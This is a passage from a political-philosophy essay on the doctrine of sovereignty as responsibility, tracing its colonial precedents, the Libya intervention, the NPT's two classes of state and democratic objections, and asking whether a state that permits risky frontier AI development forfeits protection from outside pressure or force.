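The objection is convincing about Haass's forfeiture and about the duty to prevent, which sorts governments partly by their institutions. It is less convincing about the 2005 text, because the ban on genocide binds every state, and a state can comply without resembling Europe. But under the 2005 text, as under the colonial standard, a few powerful states decide which others have failed to comply.

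### How trusteeship served empires

The idea that sovereigns owe duties to foreigners has a worse history. *Sovereign Trusteeship and Empire* (Fitzmaurice 2015) shows how Europeans justified conquest with each of three ideas underlying Benvenisti's theory: human fellowship, self-preservation and concern for other people's interests.

In the sixteenth century the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued that common humanity gave Spaniards a right to travel and mix with the peoples of the Americas. In 1612 William Strachey, secretary of the Virginia Company's colony, turned this into a case for war. He wrote that the Powhatans could not lawfully refuse trade, and that the English could draw their swords in defence if the Powhatans met them with violence. The Company's minutes show that its members had earlier agreed not to publish a justification until the Powhatans gave them cause, which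 they expected to happen soon, once the Powhatans saw the size of the approaching fleet.

Concern for other people's interests was just as easy to use in defense of colonization. Robert Gray, who wrote in support of the Virginia colony, claimed that people would be vanquished "to their unspeakable profite and gaine". At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers condemned the slave trade and declared that they wanted to improve the well-being of Africans. The British jurist Travers Twiss argued that the Congo had no territorial sovereignty of the modern kind, so Europeans could supply it without violating anyone's rights. He did not disclose that he was working for King Leopold II of Belgium. Leopold's Congo Free State curtailed the slave trade but effectively enslaved the population, and several million people died.

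Twiss's argument resembles the modern rule that outsiders may step in where a state is unable to act. Knowing about past abuses also did not prevent new ones. The French lawyer Frantz Despagnet condemned the "pretended right to spread civilisation" as a cover for plunder, and then defended French protectorates in Tunisia and the Congo.

Fitzmaurice compares the ideas to tools that people can put to new uses, and he does not reject them outright. He thinks we can judge an appeal to trusteeship only by who makes it and in what circumstances. Benvenisti's version does fairly well by that test, because it gives strong states no new powers abroad. The outward route to a claim over frontier AI loses that safeguard when it adds forfeiture.

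The legal scholar Evan Criddle has proposed conditions on intervention to restore some protection. According to the *Introduction* (2015) to the journal issue containing Fitzmaurice's article, intervening states would have to consult the people they claim to protect, respect human rights themselves and answer for any abuse of their authority. Accountability for abuse would have mattered most in the Congo, and it is also the hardest requirement to impose on a powerful state.

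### African authorship and article 4(h)

Supporters of the doctrine often reply that it came from Africa. Deng is Sudanese, and in 2000 African governments adopted the Constitutive Act of the African Union. Article 4(h) gives the Union the right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if its Assembly of heads of state so decides. ICISS reported later, at the end of 2001. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2021), which promotes the doctrine, writes that the UN was following the African Union's lead in 2005 and that African and other southern governments helped to secure agreement at that year's summit.

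Getachew thinks that supporters use these "putatively African" origins to avoid answering the charge of neo-imperialism. Gabriel Mares rejects both sides' history. In *Recovering African contestation and innovation in global politics*, he argues that sovereignty as responsibility grew out of the problems of decolonisation, not the end of the Cold War. Deng built his case around people displaced inside their own countries, and Mares argues that Deng had to work out that category against the rise of the postcolonial state.

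If Mares is right, Western governments did not simply invent the idea and impose it. But we can't infer from a rule's origin who will use it, or against whom. Under Article 4(h), every government that votes on an intervention could be the subject of the next vote, and none has a veto, whereas the 2005 text leaves the decision to a Council whose permanent members can veto action against themselves.

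African leaders have been reluctant to use the African Union's power to intervene in member states. In December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council authorised a force of 5,000 for Burundi, where a political crisis had turned violent, and threatened to recommend intervention under article 4(h) if the government did not admit the force. The government refused, and the heads of state decided not to send it. Deciding as equals made member states less likely to abuse the power, but it did not help the Burundians who were in danger.

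### The 2009 debate

Governments argued over selectivity in July 2009, when the UN General Assembly discussed how to put the 2005 commitment into practice. All but 12 of the 192 member states took part, 94 by speaking and 86 through one of the speakers, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Facts about the 2009 General Assembly debate on the Responsibility to Protect* (2009).

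The Assembly's president that year was Miguel d'Escoto Brockmann, a Catholic priest and former foreign minister of Nicaragua. In a concept note sent to members beforehand, d'Escoto (2009) wrote that colonial powers had used arguments like the responsibility to protect, and that the doctrine must not become a "jemmy [crowbar] in the door of national sovereignty". He thought that if an outside agency took over a government's duty to protect its people, they would stop being bearers of rights and become the agency's wards.

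Mahmood Mamdani, a Ugandan scholar who has written extensively on Darfur, made the same charge in his essay *Responsibility to protect or right to punish?* (2011, first published in 2010). He feared a world in which some states were sovereign while much of Africa and the Middle East lived under a kind of trusteeship. He also complained that the International Criminal Court (ICC) pursued Africans and ignored American conduct in Iraq.

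In his opening statement, d'Escoto Brockmann (*Statement of Mr. Miguel d'Escoto Brockmann*, 2009) asked whether the rules would be applied equally to every state or only "by the strong against the weak". He mentioned the veto, but his better example was the International Criminal Court. The Security Council can refer crimes in a non-member country to the court, as it did with Darfur in 2005, even though three of the Council's permanent members (China, Russia and the United States) have not joined the court either. He also compared Darfur, where public opinion in the permanent members' countries supported intervention, with Gaza, where it did not.

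In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted illegally by supporting armed groups fighting the government of Nicaragua, d'Escoto Brockmann's own country. More than two decades later, he said, the United States had paid no compensation. He thought states should meet their existing obligations before anyone gave them new ones.

He doubted that the doctrine was necessary, because the Security Council could have acted lawfully in Rwanda and chose not to. Evans had used much the same reasoning against Feinstein and Slaughter's "duty to prevent".

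The participants disagreed about what the debate had shown. In his closing speech, d'Escoto Brockmann said that members were "far from reaching consensus" on how to move from theory to operation. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Implementing the Responsibility to Protect* (2020) analysed the same 94 statements and found that all but a handful of delegations refused to reopen the 2005 text, and that at least two-thirds spoke positively about the Secretary-General's report on implementing it. Neither account is neutral, but they are compatible. Most governments accepted a narrow commitment, and many of them still distrusted the states most likely to enforce it militarily. Evans understood this distrust, and wrote that former colonies were "not very keen" to acknowledge a right of intervention for the powers that had once ruled them.

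### Whether partial enforcement is better than none

The Commission answers the charge of selectivity by arguing that outsiders who cannot act everywhere may still act somewhere. This is a good answer when a lack of power is what holds them back, because the people an army can save from one massacre are still worth saving even if it cannot stop another.

The Commission's answer does not address d'Escoto Brockmann's comparison, which concerned states that could exert pressure on a government but shield it instead. It also does not address the effect on everyone else. When enforcement follows alliances, a weak government learns that a powerful ally will protect it better than a good record, and the rule deters much less. The answer therefore justifies a particular rescue better than it justifies the system that selects it.

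Critics who call the doctrine selective make two different complaints. The first is that strong states leave some victims without help, and the remedy for that is more enforcement. The second is that strong states use the doctrine to attack governments they already opposed, and more enforcement could make that worse. The 2011 war in Libya gave critics their best evidence for the second complaint.

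### Libya in 2011

In February 2011 Muammar Qaddafi's security forces fired on protesters, and the protests became an armed revolt. By mid-March his army was approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city. On 17 March the Security Council passed Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained, and all three African members voted in favour. The resolution demanded a ceasefire, imposed a no-fly zone and authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and the areas where they lived, but ruled out a foreign occupation force.

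As Getachew notes, the resolution rested on Chapter VII of the Charter, but UN officials and commentators treated it as an application of the responsibility to protect. Western air strikes began two days later and lasted seven months. In April, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint newspaper article that protecting Libyans required an end to Qaddafi's government. NATO's operation went from protecting civilians to supporting the rebels, and it ended with Qaddafi dead and a provisional government in power. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's test of right intention.

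Evans called the intervention a success and told an interviewer that equally quick action in the 1990s would have saved 8,000 lives at Srebrenica and 800,000 in Rwanda. *Find common ground with critics to work out norm*, a 2012 commentary in The Japan Times, presented Libya as proof that the doctrine offered an alternative to both indifference and unilateral war.

A defender could add that civilians would never have been safe while Qaddafi ruled, and that a ceasefire might only have delayed an attack on Benghazi. That may be true, but this reasoning turns a mandate to protect people from their government into a mandate to remove it, without requiring a vote on the change. In 2016, a British parliamentary committee concluded that the UK government had failed to verify the threat to civilians, and that a limited operation had drifted into regime change.

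Getachew rejects the view that the intervention in Libya was a good principle badly applied. She argues that regime change, instability and displacement tend to follow military intervention however carefully the Council words its mandate, and that the doctrine enables such interventions by giving powerful states the authority to judge weak ones. One war cannot establish that general claim, and regime change in Libya was a choice. NATO could have stopped once Benghazi was safe, and the African Union was trying to negotiate a settlement, an effort that Resolution 1973 mentioned. Still, Getachew is right about the institution, because the states that chose regime change did not have to justify it to anyone who could stop them.

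Brazil, then a member of the Council, proposed a remedy in November 2011 called Responsibility while Protecting. States would have to exhaust peaceful means before using force, and any operation would have to stay within its mandate and do less harm than it prevented. The Council would monitor how states carried out its resolutions. Some Western governments objected that a fixed sequence of steps could lead to deaths in an emergency, and Brazil later softened that requirement.

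Monitoring would have exposed what was happening in Libya but probably not stopped it, because France, the United Kingdom and the United States could each have vetoed a resolution to end the operation. An expiry date would be a stronger check. If the authority to use force lapsed after, say, sixty days, the intervening states would have to win another vote to continue, and another permanent member could veto the renewal.

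No such reform followed, and the consequences became clear in Syria, where Russia and China vetoed even milder resolutions and Russia cited Libya as a reason. A proposal to inspect AI facilities would meet the same suspicion. A host government that agreed to let inspectors check one kind of risk would want to know how to keep the mandate from growing.

### The causes of a state's failure

Getachew also argues that putting the primary responsibility on the state burdens weak states with political and economic crises "that are not fully of their own making". Unequal trade rules, loan conditions and foreign companies' legal privileges can weaken a government before it collapses. Describing outsiders as a reserve that steps in after a state fails leaves out the part they have already played in its failure.

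D'Escoto Brockmann made a more specific version of this objection in his concept note. He blamed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank for advising poor countries to cut subsidies and switch to cash crops, and argued that fairer economic arrangements would prevent many of the crises that lead to calls for protection.

How much this explains varies from case to case. Bad loan conditions may help bring a country to the edge of civil war, but a government that massacres a village is responsible for it, whatever its creditors did earlier. The argument gives stronger grounds for adding to outsiders' duties than for reducing the state's. Getachew accepts that the argument does not settle what to do once a massacre is under way.

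The political philosopher Cristina Lafont, whose work Getachew discusses at length, thinks the doctrine can accommodate the point. If a state must protect its people's rights, it can demand that others stop preventing it from doing so. Developing countries have made this argument against World Trade Organization patent rules that keep medicines expensive. Getachew finds this the most persuasive defence of the doctrine, but doubts that anyone can so easily separate a principle from the interventions it was made for.

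The dispute bears on the earlier example, in which criminals use an American AI model to shut down foreign hospitals. On a narrow reading of the inward duty, the government of the attacked country has failed because it did not protect its hospitals. Outsiders might offer it training or criticise it, while the United States, which permitted the model's release, would face no questions. Lafont's reading would let that government demand that the United States control the source of the danger.

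### The two classes of state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Anyone designing international controls on a dangerous technology will probably look to the NPT, which writes inequality between states into law. The treaty does not distinguish between types of regime, as Feinstein and Slaughter complained, but Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that qualify now hold the permanent seats on the Security Council.

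The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to renounce nuclear weapons and accept international safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty does not require safeguards of the five, though each has volunteered some facilities. In return, Article IV promises the other parties access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, without setting a deadline. India never signed, and Indian officials have called the arrangement nuclear apartheid.

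D'Escoto Brockmann's complaint about states that benefit from treaties "to which they are not subject" only partly fits the NPT. The five recognised nuclear powers do have obligations under it, and the other members agreed to their lower status, which colonised peoples never did. Nearly every state has joined, presumably because most governments would rather live with five nuclear powers than with thirty. But resentment has grown as the promised disarmament has not happened. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations.

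An AI agreement could reproduce the two classes without naming them. If it banned new systems above a certain level but let existing ones run, the United States and China would keep the most capable systems and every other country would promise not to build comparable ones. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids this on paper by applying its limits on training to every member. The proposal by Scher and colleagues is closer to the NPT's bargain, since it offers access to permitted AI in exchange for restraint.

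Copying the NPT's inspection rules for frontier AI would be a mistake. Those rules place the heaviest burden on states without nuclear weapons, which made some sense when the aim was to stop the weapons from spreading. The main danger from frontier AI at present comes from the leading states, so under the same rules inspectors would spend most of their time in countries that could not build a dangerous system. The leading states do have a reason to accept inspection that the nuclear powers lacked. Unlike a nuclear arsenal, which mainly threatens other countries, an AI system that escaped control would also threaten the country that built it. Governments will only accept inspection for this reason if they believe such an escape is possible.

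### Whether the risk of extinction changes the answer

*What if states don't listen?* argues that uneven enforcement is justified despite its drawbacks when extinction is at stake. This extends the Commission's answer on selectivity, but that answer is weaker for extinction risk than for massacres. Stopping one massacre saves people whatever happens elsewhere, while removing one source of extinction risk helps little if larger sources remain, because any one of them could kill everybody.

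In a hypothetical case, two strong states each run an AI project with a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, and a weak state runs one with a 1 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 19.8 per cent. Stopping only the weak state's project lowers it to 19 per cent. In a world of eight billion people, that reduction would save more than 60 million lives on average, so uneven enforcement can still be useful.

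But the gain would disappear if the unequal treatment raised the risk of each remaining project even slightly, from 10 to about 10.5 per cent. That could happen if one strong state saw the other's action as a bid for dominance and hurried its own work, or if governments that feared being next stopped sharing information. A strong state might also feel less pressure to restrain its own companies once it had dealt with another state's.

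The essay's argument is therefore stronger for pandemics than for frontier AI. An outbreak could begin in a laboratory almost anywhere, so a rule that exempted the major powers would still cover many of the likely sources, whereas most of the leading AI developers are in the exempt states. A rule that lets the size of a possible disaster make up for thin evidence would also suit any government looking for an excuse, as the Virginia Company was.

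AI also reverses the usual positions in the anti-imperial critique. Under the outward route, the state accused of failing would be the United States or China, and most of the people with a complaint would live in weaker countries. Getachew's history offers those countries a better model than forfeiture. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence, wanted sovereignty to protect new states from the arbitrary power of stronger ones, but he did not think they could get that protection alone. In 1960 he persuaded Ghana to write into its constitution a power to surrender sovereignty to a future union of African states. Governments outside the AI race could combine more loosely to bargain for safety information, a hearing and inspections, using their minerals, markets and sites for data centres as leverage. They would not need to claim that a host state had lost any sovereignty.

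## The objection that outsiders displace a people's own control of its government

Philip Cunliffe, a political scientist then at the University of Kent, objected to the doctrine on democratic grounds. He argued that a government should answer to the people it rules, and that making it answer to an international community as well weakens their control over it. He would still object if outsiders applied the doctrine to every state alike, though many complaints from former colonies would then lose their force. In an essay for E-International Relations, *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Liberal Dystopianism*, he called it a mistake to see the doctrine's troubles as one more victory of hypocrisy over universal values.

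### Responsible for a people or to it

Cunliffe (2016) points out in *From ISIS to ICISS* that nobody argues for irresponsible sovereigns, so saying that states have responsibilities is close to a tautology. The important question is whom they answer to. ICISS treated answering to citizens and to the international community as compatible, while Cunliffe thinks the two compete.

Cunliffe reasons that a state has rights against other states because it represents a people. If it must also meet other states' standards before they will leave it alone, its people govern themselves only with foreign permission. Ministers then have to watch other governments as well as their voters, and can tell the voters that international obligations leave them no choice. They become responsible for their people, as a guardian is for a child, and less accountable to them. Cunliffe calls this paternalism and suggests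 it helps explain why China supported the doctrine, since an authoritarian government might well like a world where states look after their peoples more than they answer to them.

Cunliffe offers little evidence that outsiders have displaced people's control of their governments in states under outside pressure. His better examples come from the states that intervene. Some American constitutional lawyers argued that President Obama violated the constitution in 2011 when he substituted UN authorisation for congressional approval of the Libyan air campaign. In September 2014, after Parliament had voted for air strikes in Iraq, David Cameron said that he would extend them to Syria without another vote if there was a humanitarian catastrophe. But President Truman had relied on UN resolutions to fight in Korea without a vote in Congress half a century before ICISS reported, so the doctrine at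 most gave leaders another excuse for using force without a legislative vote.

Etzioni, who supported the doctrine, saw the same problem. In a 2006 article that shares its title with Deng's book, he noted that an international forum could find a government irresponsible without giving its citizens any chance to influence the judgement. He wrote that this left "a gaping hole" in the foundation of democratic theory.

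Cunliffe also argues that the doctrine shifts the burden of justification from the intervening state, which used to have to defend its breach of the rule, to the other state, which now has to explain why it deserves to be left alone. Cunliffe (2010), in *Dangerous duties*, compares this to abolishing the presumption of innocence. The comparison is fair to Feinstein and Slaughter's duty to prevent, but not to ICISS or the 2005 text, which both leave it to outsiders to make the case for acting.

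### A duty that no outsider has to perform

When a state fails, responsibility passes to the international community, but no particular member has to act. Cunliffe, following the political theorist Michael Walzer, calls this an imperfect duty, meaning one that belongs to no specific agent. (Benvenisti used the term in a different sense.) Strong states can therefore intervene only when it suits them. They could do that before 2001 too, but claiming a right to intervene aroused suspicion about their motives, whereas now they can invoke a shared responsibility and say they are acting for humanity.

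Busser (2013), in *Global Ethics and the Power Relations of Responsibility*, distinguishes between acting responsibly by one's own standards and being answerable to others who can demand an account and impose consequences. Under the doctrine, a failing state is answerable to others in this way, while the states that might intervene mostly have only their own consciences and one another to satisfy.

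Louise Arbour, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, tried to give the duty more substance. She relied on a 2007 International Court of Justice ruling that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, because it had strong links with the perpetrators and failed to use its influence. Arbour inferred that neighbours and powerful states with global reach have heavier duties to prevent atrocities. Cunliffe replied that Serbia and Bosnia had recently been parts of one country, so their links were a poor guide to relations between other neighbours. He added that basing duties on reach amounts to letting strong states police weak ones.

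Cunliffe can't easily make both complaints. If the problem is that nobody has to act, then assigning the duty to particular states is an improvement, and the states best able to help are the obvious choice. Such a duty doesn't have to enlarge their powers either. In the Serbian case, the Court said that a state may act to prevent genocide only within the limits of international law, so the duty requires a state to use its influence but doesn't authorize it to invade.

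Cunliffe's argument about what happens after an intervention is stronger. He writes that even an oppressed people has some political relationship with its own government, but it has no institution through which to hold a foreign power to account. The Kosovo Liberation Army had been fighting for self-government, yet Kosovo was under international administration from 1999 to 2008. Cunliffe also cites the political scientist Roland Paris, who observed that so many agencies share the work of rebuilding a country after a war that no single body answers for the result. By contrast, Cunliffe remarks, it was clear who was in charge when the League of Nations let Britain and France run territories much like colonies.

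Cunliffe believes that the people themselves should restrain an abusive state, as the American and French revolutionaries did. This offers little to a minority whose government is killing it, perhaps with the majority's support. Cunliffe answers that Rousseau's idea of the general will can reconcile the interests of majorities and minorities, but that idea would not protect a minority from an armed militia. He admits that some interventions may be necessary, but he would keep the rule against them absolute and have a state that breaks it admit the breach and accept the political consequences. Victims would probably fare no better under that arrangement, because those consequences would deter honest rescuers as well as dishonest ones.

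When a government massacres part of its people, the victims have already lost any share in its decisions, so outsiders who stop the killing take little self-government away from them. Cunliffe's objection is weakest against intervention to stop the four crimes named in the 2005 World Summit Outcome. It is stronger against wider versions of the doctrine, under which outsiders would judge how a government handles finance, public health or technology, matters on which citizens reasonably disagree and can change their minds.

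### Self-rule, equality and power

In *What Use for Sovereignty Today?*, the Finnish international lawyer Koskenniemi (2010) uses a thought experiment to explain why a people should keep control of its government even if outsiders would govern it better. A global corporation called Supernova has the world's best methods for producing security and welfare. It offers to raise living standards in Africa or Japan beyond anything their own governments could achieve, if it receives sovereignty over them. Koskenniemi expects most readers to find this a nightmare, because they want a part in deciding how they live and would lose it however well Supernova performed.

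He opposes the view that sovereignty is only a tool for delivering security and welfare, and that outsiders may take it over when a government uses it badly. People disagree about what those goals mean. Security can mean protection from terrorists or freedom from the police, and making one group more secure may make another less so. People who all want to end poverty still disagree about whether to open the economy or protect its industries. Experts can inform such choices, but they have no technical method for making them, so it matters who decides and how others can contest the decision.

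Jean Cohen, a political theorist at Columbia University, defends sovereignty without treating it as absolute. In *Whose Sovereignty?*, Cohen (2004) warned that the United States was developing a version of universal rights that could justify self-interested interventions. She wrote that giving up the presumption of sovereignty and non-intervention then was "both premature and dangerous". She wanted instead to build on the UN Charter's principle of sovereign equality by combining it with human rights and collective security. Equality matters for self-government because a people whose state ranks below others must live partly under rules those others make.

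Unlike Cunliffe, Cohen would strengthen international institutions. Scheuerman (2014) writes in *Globalization, Constitutionalism, and Sovereignty* that her later book favours federations in which sovereign states cooperate closely on common problems without merging into a larger state. On her view, a state can accept extensive duties and remain self-governing, as long as it helps make the rules and they bind the other states equally.

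Jeremy Moses, a political scientist in New Zealand, doubts that legal rules can remove sovereignty. In *Sovereignty as irresponsibility?*, Moses (2012) distinguishes two theories. In the first, which includes sovereignty as responsibility, sovereignty is a legal status that rules can grant, limit or suspend. In the second, which he draws from Thomas Hobbes, Carl Schmitt and the American realist Hans Morgenthau, sovereignty is the power to make the final decision. A resolution that a government has forfeited its sovereignty does not take away its army or police. Outsiders strong enough to take these away would hold the power of final decision themselves, with nobody above them.

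Moses argues that supporters of the doctrine neglect this problem, particularly in the tests of right authority and reasonable prospects. The right authority test gives the decision to the Security Council, which can impose it only on states too weak to resist. The reasonable prospects test excludes attacks on major powers, so those states keep the kind of sovereignty that the doctrine was supposed to replace. Morgenthau thought that the Council could in principle act as a sovereign over weaker states, but that its permanent members would disagree too much for it to do so.

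This is a good argument about enforcement, but it does not show that powerful states lack duties. A debtor whom no court can reach still owes the money. The argument also supports Cunliffe less than it might seem to. If sovereignty is simply the power to decide, a military junta has as much of it as an elected parliament, and outsiders who overthrow either have only replaced one power with another. Cunliffe's position requires sovereignty to be a relationship between a people and its state, which he explicitly distinguishes from arbitrary power.

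### Replies from history and democratic theory

Critics often contrast the doctrine with a traditional sovereignty that carried no duties. Stuenkel (2014), in *The Myth of Traditional Sovereignty?*, summarises the conventional story that states became sovereign around the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 and were practically free from accountability until the twentieth century. Glanville (2011), in *The antecedents of 'sovereignty as responsibility'*, rejects this account and argues that sovereign authority has involved responsibilities since writers first set out the idea of sovereignty in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, although those responsibilities have varied and changed.

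Koskenniemi quotes the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who wrote in 1672 that the people's welfare should be a sovereign's supreme law. Half a century earlier, Hugo Grotius thought a ruler could go to war on behalf of another ruler's oppressed subjects. On Cunliffe's own account, the rule of non-intervention came later, in the mid-eighteenth century, with Christian Wolff and Emmerich de Vattel, which would make unconditional sovereignty the newer idea.

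Glanville's history is a good reply to the objection that the doctrine is new. It is less effective against Cunliffe, who accepts that sovereigns have duties and asks who should enforce them. Pufendorf and Grotius wrote mainly about monarchs. Cunliffe wants to protect a people's right to govern itself, an idea that became a political force with the revolutions of the following century. The long history of princes' duties does not settle whether foreigners should enforce similar duties against an elected government. Arguments for enforcement in that period also included Strachey's case for war against the Powhatans.

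Etzioni answered his own objection by arguing that a more integrated global community would hold international institutions to account for how they defined responsible sovereignty. Cunliffe calls this tautological because Etzioni inferred from the doctrine itself that such a community exists. Cunliffe is right that a future community cannot hold institutions to account now, but they could be made somewhat more accountable without one. Although a country's citizens would still be unable to dismiss a forum's members, the forum could be required to hear from them, and from opposition parties and courts, before judging their government, and to publish its reasons.

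A government can also take on an outside duty with its people's consent, by signing a treaty that an elected legislature approves. Cunliffe would accept this only up to a point, because he insists that a sovereign keep the right to renounce any agreement. Otherwise one generation could take away the next one's power to decide.

The hardest argument for Cunliffe to answer is Benvenisti's claim that self-determination itself entitles people to a say in foreign decisions that shape their lives. Cunliffe could reply that a government accountable to too many groups ends up serving none of them. This worry is serious if foreigners can punish the government for its decision, but smaller if they can only present their case and receive an answer.

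### Who has a vote on frontier AI

Suppose Canadian voters elect a government that promises to let AI systems decide claims for disability benefits. Other countries think this is cruel and threaten sanctions. The consequences fall on Canadians, who can reverse the policy at the next election. Cunliffe's objection is strongest in this case, and outsiders should limit themselves to criticism unless the policy leads to abuses on the scale that the doctrine was designed for.

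Suppose that American voters, after an open debate, elect a Congress that lets companies build ever more capable systems despite a known chance of a worldwide catastrophe. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so about 96 per cent of the people exposed to the danger live elsewhere. A majority of Americans can accept a risk on behalf of other Americans, who took part in the same election, but not on behalf of Nigerians, who have no institution through which to hold the US government to account. Cunliffe makes the same point about people at the mercy of an intervening power. China has about 17 per cent of the world's population, and even its own citizens cannot vote the government out.

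Being exposed to a risk gives outsiders a good claim to take part in the decision, but a much weaker claim to make it alone. An international agency that could halt an American company's work would have power over Americans who could not remove its officials. Nigerians could not remove them either, and some might want the medicines that a halt would delay.

A public also may not have chosen its AI policy. Voters usually choose a government for other reasons, and companies hold much of the information about what their systems can do. If citizens do not know the danger, outsiders who object to the policy are not overruling a considered popular decision. This argument is easy to abuse, though, because outsiders can always claim that voters who disagree with them were badly informed.

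Koskenniemi's point about experts also applies here. Engineers might estimate the chance that a system will escape control, and inspectors might find that a laboratory has ignored its own rules, but neither can say how much risk is worth accepting for a given benefit. If an agency of specialists set that limit for everyone, it would do a small part of what Supernova proposed. But a company that exposes the world to a danger nobody else agreed to also takes away part of people's say over which risks to accept. Koskenniemi values sovereignty because it promises people that they are not pawns "in other people's games", and that promise matters as much for people in Lagos as for people in San Francisco.

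### The claims that survive

The objection hardly applies to requests for information. If the United States told other governments what its companies' safety tests had found, and published as much as it safely could, American voters would see the published findings too and could more easily hold their own government to account. Outside scrutiny would here strengthen control at home, rather than weaken it as Cunliffe fears.

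The objection also does not rule out giving outsiders a hearing. It would take some of the government's attention away from citizens, as he warns, but it would leave the decision with their representatives. The government should hold the hearing in public, so that ministers cannot later blame foreigners for a choice they wanted to make anyway.

Safeguards with inspection are acceptable if a state agrees to them through its normal democratic process. The danger is that a president negotiates limits with another leader and then tells Congress that the country is already committed. Requiring the legislature to approve the agreement and receive the inspectors' reports would remove much of this danger. Cunliffe's right to renounce agreements is harder to accommodate. He would surely say that the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which permits attacks on former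 members, offers no real right to leave. But leaving a treaty ends only a state's own promises and does not oblige everyone else to accept whatever danger the state then creates.

Cunliffe extends his objection to "'milder' forms of coercion", which would presumably include economic pressure. But a country that refuses to sell chips to a foreign developer, or bars that developer's products, is deciding its own trade policy, and its citizens have as much right to self-government as anyone. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice found that an American trade embargo did not breach the customary rule of non-intervention. Much also depends on the purpose of the pressure, so sanctions to protect people from a danger abroad are easier to defend than sanctions to change how another country treats its own welfare claimants. They still impose hardship on people who have no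 vote in the country that ordered them.

His argument rules out using force to make a host state meet its responsibilities. The people under attack could not remove the attacking government or limit its aims, and their own government might use the emergency to silence its critics. The argument does not rule out self-defence, in which a state acts for its own people, but a claim of self-defence still requires an armed attack.

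## Whether creating a risk abroad counts as a failure of responsibility

Even Cunliffe leaves outsiders free to complain about a danger that reaches them. The doctrine of sovereignty as responsibility grew out of massacres, though, and a host government could reply that it has killed nobody by letting a company train an AI system. If the government has failed in a responsibility at all, it has failed by exposing people abroad to a danger that may never arrive.

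### Five differences from the original case

The doctrine was made for cases in which a government or militia deliberately kills people on its own territory and survivors can describe what they saw. Frontier AI differs in five ways.

| Point | Original case | Frontier AI | What survives the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | The state's own people | People everywhere, most of them abroad | Every version except the 2005 text |
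| Harm | Killing under way or about to start | A chance of mass death | Haass, Feinstein and Slaughter, Daalder and Benvenisti; ICISS for measures short of force |
| Fault | Usually deliberate | Usually negligence at most | ICISS, Daalder, Benvenisti and Haass's later "sovereign obligation" |
| Actor | Soldiers, police or militias | A private company that the state permits to operate | ICISS, Daalder, Benvenisti and sovereign obligation |
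| Evidence | Bodies, refugees and witnesses | Laboratory tests, forecasts and small incidents | Benvenisti and sovereign obligation; ICISS for mild measures |

The location of the victims is the easiest difference to reconcile. In paragraph 4.23 of its report, ICISS did not distinguish between abuses confined to one country and abuses with wider repercussions. It reasoned that extreme cases would usually threaten international peace, and the Security Council must find such a threat before it can authorise force. A danger that crosses borders meets that requirement more easily than a purely internal massacre does. The 2005 text, however, covers only a state's own populations, so foreigners cannot invoke it.

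The level of fault required by the 2005 text is another reason it does not apply here. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and crimes against humanity require knowledge of an attack on civilians. An executive who underestimates a danger has neither. The Commission's test includes neglect, which could mean that a company builds a system carelessly or that a government supervises the company carelessly. Only the government's carelessness is a failure of sovereign responsibility, so a careless company in a well-supervised industry would not show that the state had failed.

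Whether a company or the state develops the AI matters less to the victims than to proving that the government failed in its responsibility. The Commission saw no basic moral difference between state and non-state killers once lives were at stake. But a company's involvement can make the government's failure harder to prove. A government can hardly claim ignorance when its army burns a village, but it can truthfully say it didn't know what a laboratory was doing if it never asked.

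Sovereign obligation and Benvenisti's trusteeship still apply despite all five differences, but neither removes a state's protection. The versions that could remove it face problems with harm, fault or evidence. Feinstein and Slaughter were willing to act on a risk, but only against governments without internal checks, and they exempted China. Of the versions with penalties, Daalder's comes closest to covering frontier AI, because he accepted both omissions and threats that had not yet materialised as grounds for action, though he would still have had to say how large a threat must be.

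### Why expected deaths are not enough for force

Suppose, for illustration, that a training run has a 1 per cent chance of killing a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people. A tenth is 820 million, and 1 per cent of that is 8.2 million expected deaths, about ten times the number killed in the Rwandan genocide. If the deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, a host country of 340 million people would account for about 340,000 of them. The other deaths, about 7.9 million or 96 per cent of the total, would be abroad.

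The Commission's test of just cause covers large-scale loss of life "actual or apprehended". A toll of 8.2 million is large, but it is an average of a 99 percent chance that nobody dies and a 1 percent chance that 820 million people do. Paragraph 4.18 requires harm that is occurring or "imminently likely to occur", and paragraph 4.21 allows anticipatory military action on "clear evidence of likely large scale killing". A 1 percent chance is not likely in any ordinary sense. One could cite paragraph 4.20, which lists catastrophes where loss of life is merely "threatened", but that paragraph describes kinds of harm, while 4.21 deals specifically with acting before the harm begins.

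The result can look irrational. An army with a 90 per cent chance of killing 10,000 villagers (9,000 expected deaths) probably meets the test, while the training run does not, even though it causes about 900 times as many expected deaths.

There is a good reason not to let expected deaths justify the use of force. A one-in-100,000 chance of killing everybody comes to 82,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-ten-million chance comes to 820. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for a technology that has never caused such a disaster, so a government that wanted a war could justify it by picking the higher estimate. Outsiders can badly misjudge even factual questions, as they did about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

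For measures short of force, however, ICISS said that the barrier "can be set lower". Governments regulate domestic dangers with probabilities far smaller than 1 per cent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, uses a benchmark of less than one core-damaging accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and most such accidents would kill few people or none. No regulator would license a reactor that had a 1 per cent chance of killing 820 million. A risk of that size is too unlikely to justify an invasion, but it is more than enough to justify inspections.

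### When a risk becomes a failure

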